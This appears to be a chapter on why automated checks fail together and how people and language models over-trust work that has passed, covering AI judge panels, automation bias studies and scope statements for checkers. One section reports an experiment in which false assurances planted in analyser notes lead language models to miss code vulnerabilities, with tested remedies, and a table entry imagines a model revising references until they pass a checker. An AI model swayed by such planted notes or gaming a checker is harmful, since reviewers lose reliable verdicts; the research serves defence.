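Engineers faced this problem decades ago in *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Each version checks the others, and the method is most valuable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

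Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for this one problem.

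Separate teams can make the same mistake because they learned from the same books or because the specification is ambiguous. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews this history and cites later work by Les Hatton, who argued that several versions can still be more reliable than one even if their failures are related. In the table above, the second check still reduces the misses from 20% to 15.3%, though not to the 4% that would be expected if the two checks' errors were independent.

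### Panels of AI judges

Developers now often have several language models judge the same output and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people.

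All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same average accuracy. Some items are ambiguous, so the human majority is not always correct, but the judges' errors were also strongly related on items where people largely agreed.

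The formula for the effective sample size of related test items also applies to a panel of judges, treated as one group. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased it.

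Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as closely correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models from Google. The errors of leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of small open models, with an average correlation of 0.07.

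A panel's effective size describes how much separate evidence its votes contain. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just three accurate judges, GPT, Claude and Grok, reached 93.3% with an effective size of only 1.4. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel of eleven did best.

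The benefit of adding judges also varies by task. In Kohli's study, the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, though finding that judge requires a reference standard. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions for online shops, a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones but still beat every member. Iyengar found that using nine judge calls instead of one hardly changed the results on a set of mathematics problems, where at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. On difficult science questions, the extra calls raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

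### Combine checks that fail differently

An error list shows where a second check could help. Two checks that miss different errors are more useful together than two copies of the better one. For the 1,000 citations in the first example, a second existence checker could catch at most one more faulty citation, the invented source that the first one missed. A grader that reads each source and detects 80% of those that don't support the claim would catch 96 of the other 120 faulty citations. Together with the existence checker, it would raise the detection rate from 19% to at least 83%.

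Running two checks on the same faulty items and counting how many pass both shows how much their misses overlap. If each check misses 20 of 100 planted errors and the misses are independent, about 4 errors should get past both. A count near 15 means the checks tend to miss the same kinds of error, and reading those 15 items may reveal what they have in common. The planted errors should include every class on the error list.

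Using two checks can reduce either misses or false alarms, depending on how the editor combines their results. Investigating every citation that either check flags reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each check flags 5% of sound citations and their false alarms are independent, together they flag almost 10%. Investigating only the citations that both checks flag would cut false alarms to 0.25% of sound citations, but the editor would then miss every error that either check misses. If each check independently misses 20% of errors, the editor would miss 36%, compared with 20% using one check alone.

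## How people and models treat work that has passed

A person who reviews work after an automated check is a second check. If the software misses 20% of errors and an editor working alone misses 40%, 8% of errors should get past both, provided their misses are independent. But the editor usually knows what the software found. If a pass leads the editor to skim and miss 80% of the errors the software left, 16% get through.

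*Over-trust* means relying on a check more than its measured reliability warrants. People who over-trust a check make an *error of commission* when they act on a wrong flag or follow wrong advice, for example by deleting a sound citation. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a fault because the check did not flag it. Psychologists call the tendency to make such errors *automation bias*.

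Errors of omission are harder to study. A wrong deletion is visible in the edited text, but someone who overlooks a fault might have overlooked it without the check too. To measure the check's effect, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who do the same task without it.

### Editing with a spelling and grammar checker

A 2005 experiment measured both kinds of error with the language checker in Microsoft Word 2003, which underlines suspicious words and phrases. The researchers asked 65 students at an American university to correct a business letter, with the checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it flagged, and five errors that it did not flag. One unflagged error was "role-out", written for "roll-out". The researchers also divided the students into more and less skilled writers by their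 scores on standardised verbal tests.

With the checker on, both groups corrected more of the real errors that it flagged, and the less skilled writers, who did much worse without it, caught up with the others.

On the correct passages, both groups did much worse with the checker on, regardless of skill, because they changed text that was already right. One wrong suggestion can also lead to another. In the sentence "Multiple regression was run", Word suggested "regressions" and, if the writer accepted, then suggested changing "was" to "were". The new sentence is grammatical but reports several analyses instead of one.

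Skilled writers found the most unflagged errors when the checker was off. When it was on, they left about twice as many in the letter and did no better than the less skilled writers. The researchers suspected a false sense of security and a wish to avoid effort, but measured neither.

The experiment was small, with about 16 people for each combination of skill and software, and it used a single letter that mattered to none of them. It also can't tell us whether the checker helps on balance, because real letters don't contain equal numbers of flagged and unflagged errors. To work that out, let *c* be the share of errors that a check flags and *a* the share of flagged errors that the user corrects. Let *h* be the share of errors that the user would find alone, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that the user finds with the check on. Leaving false alarms aside, the check increases the number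 of errors found if *ca* + (1 − *c*)*u* is greater than *h*, which means

*c* > (*h* − *u*) / (*a* − *u*).

Suppose a skilled writer finds 70% of errors alone. With a checker on, the writer corrects 95% of the errors it flags but finds only 40% of the rest, missing twice the share missed when working alone. The checker then has to flag at least 55% of all errors to be worth turning on. By one count, Word 2003 caught only six of the 20 most common grammar errors. Current checkers may well catch more, which would make careless reading of the rest matter less.

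*Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, a doctoral thesis, calls people's interaction with spelling and grammar checkers "a surprisingly little studied subject". Zijlstra and Payne (2025), in *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, asked people to make judgements about language with help from a fictional text-editing aid. They adapted signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice in general. For example, one user might accept 90% of good suggestions and 60% of bad ones, while another accepts 40% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. By the theory's standard measure, both users tell good suggestions from bad equally well and differ only in how readily they accept suggestions.

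In the experiment, groups that used different aids differed in how readily they accepted advice. Participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but overconfident overall. Judging single items differs from editing a letter, so the experiment does not show whether the result for unflagged errors still holds.

Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how well people spell if they use spell-checkers every day. Among their 88 participants, habitual use was associated with worse spelling only in people who tended not to notice and correct their errors. Participants had chosen how often to use spell-checkers, so the checkers may not have caused the difference.

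### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Students in an experiment have little reason to care about a letter. Breast screening gives better evidence about professionals, because the people who read the mammograms (breast X-rays) do it for a living. Computer-aided detection software places marks, called prompts, on features that may indicate cancer.

After a British trial of computer-aided detection software, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied how the software's mistakes affected people reading mammograms (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). In their first study, 20 readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, and a second study followed up some unexpected results. The same group's later conference paper, *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005), focused on cancers the software had missed, including cases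 where it had placed prompts elsewhere.

The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reports that a standard analysis of the trial found no net effect of the prompts on detection. An exploratory analysis by Alberdi's group then found that the prompts had good and bad effects, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Alberdi told the site that the computer "was biasing people's decisions" in cases where the software had not correctly marked the cancer.

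A net effect of zero can hide a bias, as in this made-up example. Suppose readers working alone find 70% of cancers and the software marks 80%.

| | Found without prompts | Found with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers that the software marks | 56 | 60 |
| 20 cancers that it does not mark | 14 | 10 |
| **All 100** | **70** | **70** |

In total, the prompts appear to make no difference, but four patients benefit and four others are harmed. In a handbook chapter in *Computer Aided Detection*, the same researchers, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, argue that designers have to weigh such gains for some patients against harm to others. Designers cannot do that from a trial that reports only the total. However, exploratory analyses can find patterns that are due to chance, and results from software this old are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

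### Pathologists and wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied errors of commission among 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. This gave 560 assisted assessments. An assessment counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

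In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that matched wrong AI advice. In 29, an expert corrected a wrong answer because of correct advice. Judged by the 25% threshold, following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good. But the average error in the experts' estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. A hospital might care more about the switched answers if it uses the threshold to decide on a test, and more about the average error if it needs the percentage itself.

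The 7% figure is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. When the AI was wrong and the expert had been right, the experts gave in to the wrong advice more than 7% of the time. However, estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some experts might have changed their answers two weeks later without any advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

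Most experts moved part of the way to the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by dividing how far an expert moved from their first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. If the true figure was 20%, the revised estimate of 30% would still put the tissue on the wrong side of the threshold.

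Average reliance on the AI was 0.51. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when the experts had only ten seconds per image. The experts changed 19 correct answers to wrong ones in each condition, but those wrong answers were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### When the tool explains its verdict

People who review AI-generated answers often get help, such as a link to the source, a relevant passage or an explanation from a second AI system. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds of help in a study of 162 crowd workers. Each participant judged 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, of which 30% were wrong on average. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, and a third saw an explanation written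 by a language model.

The overall accuracy of the three groups did not differ significantly, but the group with AI explanations accepted far more answers. The published averages are enough to estimate what share of the wrong answers each group accepted. Accuracy and the acceptance rate both include the correct answers people accept, but accuracy adds the wrong answers they reject, while the acceptance rate adds the wrong answers they accept. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, accuracy minus the acceptance rate is 0.3(1 − 2*m*), where *m* is the share of wrong answers people accept. For the group with AI explanations, the difference is 80.8% − 86.5%, so *m* is about 60%.

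| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Remaining error rate (calculated) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

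The calculated rows are approximate, but they agree with Irons and colleagues' finding that people given AI explanations detected significantly fewer wrong answers than either of the other groups. The three accuracy figures look similar because most answers were correct, and the explanations also made people more willing to accept correct ones. A company that judged the explanations by accuracy alone could easily conclude that they save time with almost no drawback.

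The experiment tested AI explanations under unfavorable conditions, however. The researchers told the language model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, and participants could not read the article themselves. Some of the participants' trust was therefore reasonable, given what they had been told. An honest checker that linked to the source might do less harm.

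Irons and colleagues suggest that the important difference is between finding evidence and recommending a decision. Readers shown passages from the article have to decide for themselves, while an explanation that ends in a verdict makes them more likely to agree. However, people with passages appeared less accurate than those with the full article on answers that summarised or listed several points, though the difference was not significant. They also rejected about one correct answer in six, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm it.

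### Language models trust assurances more than alarms

Developers increasingly give the output of one check to a language model, which makes the final judgement. In software security, for example, a *static analyser* inspects a program without running it, and a language model reads the analyser's notes along with the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when the notes are wrong.

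Liu and Gao used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions. One function in each pair contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and the other was the repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four companies made 16,572 judgements about whether functions were vulnerable or safe. Liu and Gao changed the notes but not the code. In some cases they added a *false assurance* to a vulnerable function, claiming that the code contained a safety check that it lacked. In others they added a *false alarm* to a repaired function, claiming that an existing safety check was missing.

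A model could disprove either kind of note by reading the function. According to one false assurance, line 12 checked that a value was not negative. The line actually only returned −1.

Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. With false assurances, the share of vulnerable functions that the model deepseek-chat detected fell from 75% to 64%. Four of seven models tested later also detected significantly fewer, with the largest drop at 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy. For deepseek-chat, they raised the share of repaired functions correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%, because the model examined the place named in the alarm, found the safety check there and judged the function safe.

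The models' written answers point to the same difference. Deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of those to false assurances. It often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to another part of the code.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this effect, because a model that calls almost every function vulnerable has little room to respond to an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, again compared with true notes:

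asymmetry = (change in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (change in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms).

The two changes would be equal if the models followed both kinds of note equally. In the seven later models, false assurances increased "safe" verdicts by an average of 11 percentage points, while false alarms reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. The average asymmetry was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24. Liu and Gao had predicted this in writing before running the seven models, but did not deposit the prediction publicly until afterwards.

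The two kinds of note also differ in how hard they are to disprove. A model can refute an alarm by finding one safety check, but to refute an assurance it must establish that no such check exists. Liu and Gao tested whether this difference explained the result by asking deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check it. Difficulty may still explain part of the result, since the model was less likely to refute all the false claims about a function when they were assurances.

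Some models were exceptions. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and kimi-k2.6, which called most functions vulnerable, hardly responded to either. The size of the effect also varied between samples. Across all the functions Liu and Gao tested with deepseek-chat, false assurances lowered detection by 8 points, the same drop as for qwen-plus. The false assurance replaced a true note about the same danger, so losing that warning may explain part of any drop. The experiment covered single functions in two programming languages, with notes written for the purpose, so production tools may have larger or smaller effects.

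An explicit assurance is stronger than the absence of a flag. It is closer to a report that says "sources verified" than to a word that a spellchecker has not underlined.

### Which remedies worked

Liu and Gao tried to make the model more careful by rewording each assurance as a claim "to verify". This seemed to work very well on the functions they had used to choose the wording from four alternatives, but the improvement was smaller on new functions.

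They then developed other methods on separate data and tested the best one once on 300 unseen pairs. In that method, the model first checks every claim against the code in a separate request. The main request then lists the claims that the code contradicts, with an instruction not to rely on them.

| Remedy and model | Functions | Vulnerabilities detected despite false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded notes, deepseek-chat | Those used to choose the wording | 64% → 82% |
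| Reworded notes, deepseek-chat | New | 38% → 45%, not significant |
| Separate verification, deepseek-chat | New | 54% → 66% |
| Separate verification, qwen-plus | New | 78% → 84%, not significant |

Separate verification did not reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy when the notes were true, but it doubles the number of requests. Most of the evidence for it comes from one model, so a developer should test it again before relying on it.

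Printing the line of code that contradicted a false assurance did not help, because the models did not use the contradiction unless asked to check. Removing all assurances did not help with the vulnerable functions either, and it made the models miss more vulnerabilities when the notes were true. Silently deleting refuted claims worked less well than showing them as refuted. This suggests that a citation checker should keep a failed claim in the report, with a note of what is wrong, so that a later reviewer can see it.

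Liu and Gao also had the model judge the code before it saw the notes. This helped it use true notes but did little against false assurances. They cite a similar method in which people make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, which earlier research found reduces over-reliance.

### Do experts do the same?

Research is mixed on whether people over-trust automated advice. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that help people analyse data. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not.

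The participants and their tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Five of the studies that found the bias used workers from an online marketplace, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar tasks. Where experts did their own kind of work, the evidence of bias was much weaker, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. (The survey describes three studies with weaker evidence, which would bring the total to ten rather than nine, so its exact counts are uncertain.)

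People whose patients or pupils depend on an answer have more reason to read carefully than workers paid by the task, who benefit from finishing quickly. This fits both the verification experiment, whose participants were crowd workers, and the spelling experiment, where the students had no stake in the letter. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might accept AI explanations less readily than the crowd workers did.

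But stakes may not be the whole explanation. The studies that found bias also tended to involve predictions about the future, which are harder to verify than facts about the present. Counting studies for and against doesn't measure the size of their effects, and a small study can easily miss a modest effect. The pathologists were experts doing a familiar task, and they still changed some correct answers to match wrong advice. So it is reasonable to expect experts to over-trust less than crowd workers, but not to assume that they won't over-trust at all.

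### When relying on a check makes sense

Paying less attention to something that a reliable check has passed is not a mistake in itself. The time saved can go to errors that the check cannot see. Re-examining a passed item is worthwhile if

*rhM* > *t*,

where *r* is the chance that it contains an error of the kind in question, *h* the chance that the reviewer will find that error, *M* the cost of missing it and *t* the cost of the reviewer's time.

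Whether to recheck work that has passed can depend on the type of error, even within the same work. The 954 citations that passed the existence checker in the first example included one invented source and 120 real sources that did not support the claim. An editor who searched for every source again, at two minutes each, would need about 32 hours and would find only the invented one. If the editor instead read each source in ten minutes and recognised every mismatch, they would find one faulty citation every 80 minutes on average, so they should read the sources rather than repeat the searches.

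Reviewers are less likely to over-trust a check when they are given a specific question, such as "Does this source support this sentence?", than when they are asked to look over a report that has passed verification.

Distrusting a check also has a drawback, because people who repeat its work have less time for anything else. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, giving reviewers passages instead of the full article cut the time per correct judgement by more than a quarter, with no significant loss of accuracy. If those times are typical of all judgements, a reviewer would detect about 17 wrong answers an hour with the full article and about 26 with passages. A reviewer with AI explanations would also detect about 17, but would accept about 25 wrong answers in that hour, compared with six for each of the other methods.

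A team may need to change how much it relies on a check from one year to the next, because the check, the work or the reviewers may have changed. Users are unlikely to notice this need, because an error that the check misses usually gives them no reason to doubt the check. A team can test whether the check's results make reviewers less careful by planting a few errors that the check cannot detect and giving the work to two groups of its usual reviewers, with only one group seeing the results. If the group that sees the results finds fewer of the planted errors, the results are making its members less careful.

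## State what was not tested

A check also affects how people treat the items it leaves unmarked. If an editor publishes a report with 46 of its 1,000 citations flagged, readers may trust the other 954 more than they would if the report had no flags. Some extra trust is reasonable, because the flags did pick out faulty citations. But readers who don't know what the check looked for have to guess how much, and they may guess far too high.

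### How a warning changes the items without one

The best evidence comes from fact-checking. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began labeling some false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how such warnings affect the stories that don't carry one. They asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 true and 12 invented. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a warning on six of the invented headlines.

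In the group that saw warnings on some false headlines, those headlines received an average rating of 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for false headlines in the group that saw no warnings. But false headlines without a warning were rated slightly higher in the first group, at 0.229. True headlines were also rated higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. Pennycook and colleagues call this increase the *implied truth effect*. It was about a third as large as the direct effect of a warning, and both effects were small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the warnings or didn't understand them.

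In a second experiment, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
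| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people became more willing to share every unstamped headline, including the false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it.

If most false items go unmarked, warnings can do more harm than good. In this experiment, a stamp lowered willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while the lack of one raised it by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same, stamps would increase overall sharing of false headlines unless fact-checkers caught at least 32% of them (6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7)). They might not, because participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues point out that the implied truth effect may be smaller if people believe that most headlines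 go unchecked. Participants also only said what they would consider sharing, and did not share anything.

### What an unmarked item is worth

The readers in these experiments were not irrational. Suppose there are 100 headlines, 50 true and 50 false. Fact-checkers examine half of each kind, make no errors, and mark only the false ones. They mark 25 headlines and leave 75 unmarked, of which 50 are true. An unmarked headline therefore has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%.

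In general, if *t* is the share of headlines that are true and *k* is the share that fact-checkers examine, an unmarked headline is true with probability

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *k*)).

If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 true headlines they have verified, 50 headlines remain unmarked and 25 of them are true, so the probability that an unmarked headline is true goes back to 50%. Pennycook and colleagues proved a more general version that allows for fact-checker errors. Whatever a reader believed at the start, the lack of a warning should make them more confident that an item is true if only false items are marked, and should not change their confidence if verified items are marked too.

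Readers misjudge unmarked headlines when they don't know *k*, the share of headlines that fact-checkers examine. If fact-checkers examine only 1%, an unmarked headline is true 50.3% of the time, but a reader who thinks they examine half will put the chance at 67%. Marking the verified headlines lets the reader see how many the fact-checkers examined.

The return to 50% also depends on how the fact-checkers choose what to examine. If they start with suspicious headlines, they might examine 40 of the 50 false ones and only 10 of the true ones. The unmarked headlines would then be 10 false and 40 true, so 80% of them would be true even if readers could see all three groups. A publisher that checks suspicious items first should tell its readers that it does so.

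### Show three states

Every item should be marked as passed, flagged, or not checked. Many tools mark only the flagged items, so an item that was never checked looks the same as one that passed.

"Not checked" has to include items that the software tried and failed to examine. A citation checker may fail to read a reference in a scanned PDF or get no response from a database. Counting such a citation as passed would hide a possible fault, while flagging it would create false alarms, as happened in Jeong's biomedical audit when overloaded servers refused requests.

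A check answers a particular question, so each item needs a state for each question the reader cares about:

| Citation | Does the source exist? | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed | Not checked |
| 2 | Flagged: no matching record | Not checked |
| 3 | Not checked: database unavailable | Not checked |
| 4 | Passed | Passed: read by an editor |

Without the column headings, a reader could take "passed" as an answer to a different question. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found this kind of mistake with labels on AI-generated images. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether the claims in news posts were true. Each post had a human-made or AI-generated image, and some participants saw the AI-generated images labeled "AI-Generated". The label describes how the image was made and does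 not indicate whether the claim beside it is true.

Participants nevertheless tended to take the label as a sign that the claim was false. This helped them with false claims beside AI-generated images, which they judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the labels also made them less likely to believe true claims beside AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images, which had no label. Overall, the groups with labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without, though the differences were small. The labels made no clear difference to whether participants believed true claims beside human-made images.

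Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held discussions before the survey with 18 people, who had doubts about how labelling would work in practice but considered it helpful for avoiding deception. People's opinion of a label is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they do when they see it.

For the citation checker, "source found" is a better mark than "verified" because readers are less likely to conclude that the source supports the text. The mark also has to be reliable, because a "passed" mark on a faulty item may do more harm than no mark, as it did when language models received false assurances about code. In the sharing experiment, marking verified headlines also made people less willing to share true headlines that were unmarked.

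### Write a scope statement

Marks on individual items show what happened to each one, but not how often the check is wrong. For that, a result needs a *scope statement*, a short description of what was tested, how well, and what was not tested. Its list of gaps comes from the error list, and its rates come from measurements on planted errors and random samples.

Suppose the editor tested the existence checker in September 2026. The editor planted 150 invented sources, and the checker missed 5. The editor also drew three citations at random from each of 100 recent reports, and an expert read every source. The expert found that 45 of the 300 citations were faulty, 9 with invented sources and 36 with real sources that did not support the statement. The checker flagged all 9 invented sources, none of the 36, and 5 of the 255 sound citations, so 286 of the 300 passed.

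The editor can now publish the following statement with the report of 1,000 citations:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Each cited source exists, and its title and authors match a database record. |
| Result | Of 1,000 citations, 954 passed and 46 were flagged. None were left unchecked. |
| Errors the check can detect | Invented sources, and some wrong titles and authors. |
| Errors it cannot detect | Real sources that do not support the statement, retracted papers, mistakes in the source itself, and statements that need a citation but have none. |
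| Not tested | References to books, court decisions and works in languages other than English. |
| Test set | 150 planted inventions, and 300 citations from 100 medical reports written between March and August 2026. Tested in September 2026. |
| Misses | 5 of 150 invented sources (3.3%; 95% interval 1.4% to 7.6%). |
| False alarms | 5 of 255 sound citations (2.0%; 0.8% to 4.5%). |
| Errors left after a pass | 36 of 286 passed citations (12.6%; 9% to 17%). |
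| Conditions | Version 2.3 of the checker. One AI model wrote all the reports, and it did not see the checker's results. |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027, or until the checker, the AI model or the subject changes, or the model starts revising its references until they pass. |

The intervals treat the three citations from each report as independent, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

A typical disclaimer reads, "Citations have been verified automatically. Automated tools can make mistakes, so please check important information." Both sentences are true, but a reader could easily think that the tool compared each source with the text and that its mistakes are rare. From the scope statement, the reader learns that nobody made that comparison and that about one passing citation in eight is faulty. With that error rate, which the disclaimer omits, a doctor who relies on five passing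 citations can calculate that the chance of at least one being faulty is about 49% (1 − 0.874⁵), if the errors are independent.

Errors that the check cannot detect and conditions that nobody has tested need separate rows because they call for different responses. Undetectable errors need a different kind of check. If the checker hasn't been tested on books, a small test might show that it handles them well.

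The statement should include the expiry conditions because a result can become out of date without anyone noticing. A new AI model might invent more convincing titles, which would make the old miss rate too low. A date alone would not protect a reader if the publisher changed models the following week.

Few readers will study eleven rows, so a shorter version can appear next to the result, with a link to the full statement. It might read, "We checked that these sources exist, but not whether they support the text. In a recent sample, about one in eight passing citations was faulty." If there is room for only one number, it should usually be the share of passing items that are faulty.

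The software can fill in some of the statement, such as the version, the dates and the number of items it could not check, but a person still has to write down the claim and the known gaps. Automating part of the statement makes it more likely that someone will keep it up to date. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) notes that documentation evaluators must enter by hand has not been widely adopted.

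### Whether readers act on what they are told

Readers may ignore a check's limits even when the publisher describes them accurately. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compared 18 studies of how people use AI systems and their answers, most of which involved wrong answers or advice. Of the remedies they considered, general warnings were among the easiest for an organisation to add but had the weakest and most mixed results.

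In one of these studies, the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, warnings about AI and information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. These results don't rule out a small effect, but a publisher has little reason to expect much from a general warning.

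A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to check. More specific information seems to work better. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at finding its errors and deciding when to rely on it, in all three subject areas tested. Of the 18 studies, this is the closest to a test of a scope statement, and it supports naming the classes of error instead of warning about errors in general.

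Even a specific explanation may not stop readers from assuming that unmarked items were checked. In the sharing experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants in the group with only "FALSE" stamps that an unstamped headline could be either true or unchecked. Afterwards, 38.3% of them said that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, and another 6.3% correctly wrote that they might be either verified or unchecked. When verified headlines carried "TRUE" stamps, 16.0% thought the unstamped ones had been verified. Showing the state of each item therefore prevented more misunderstandings than an explanation at the start, but not all of them.

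Marks on individual items can also make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when these cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Such an explanation may make an answer seem complete without giving the reader anywhere to check it. For the citation report, a link to the relevant page of the source would probably help more than another sentence about the checker's limits.

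But if every citation is marked "support not checked", the marks become another general warning. A publisher could reserve a more prominent mark for citations where an error would do the most harm, such as those for drug doses.

The publisher could also require an editor to open the source for each of those citations before publication and record whether it supports the statement. If 2% of the 954 passing citations concern doses, the editor would need to read about 19 sources, which would take just over three hours at ten minutes each. Reading all 954 would take 159 hours. This check doesn't depend on readers noticing a warning, but editors might record an answer without reading the source. Planting a few citations that don't support their statements would show whether editors are reading the sources.

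Blanchard and colleagues distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies of these remedies measured reliance, but only eight of the 18 also examined scepticism or checking, and few measured either directly. So when a warning fails, it is often hard to tell whether people didn't doubt the answer, didn't check it, or checked it and missed the error. Satisfaction is no substitute for these measures. In one study, people who searched with a language model enjoyed the experience more than those who used a conventional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate.

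### What evaluators report now

Published AI evaluations often leave out much of what a scope statement would contain. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as how the evaluator had prompted the model. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. These figures come from databases of results, so developers may have published some of the missing settings elsewhere.

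Missing details make it hard to tell why results disagree. In one study, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Even the name of a benchmark can be too vague. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The score is accuracy on the advanced mathematics section of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only that claim would not know which questions the model had answered. Their reporting system, Evaluation Cards, therefore attaches each score to the exact benchmark, section and scoring rule.

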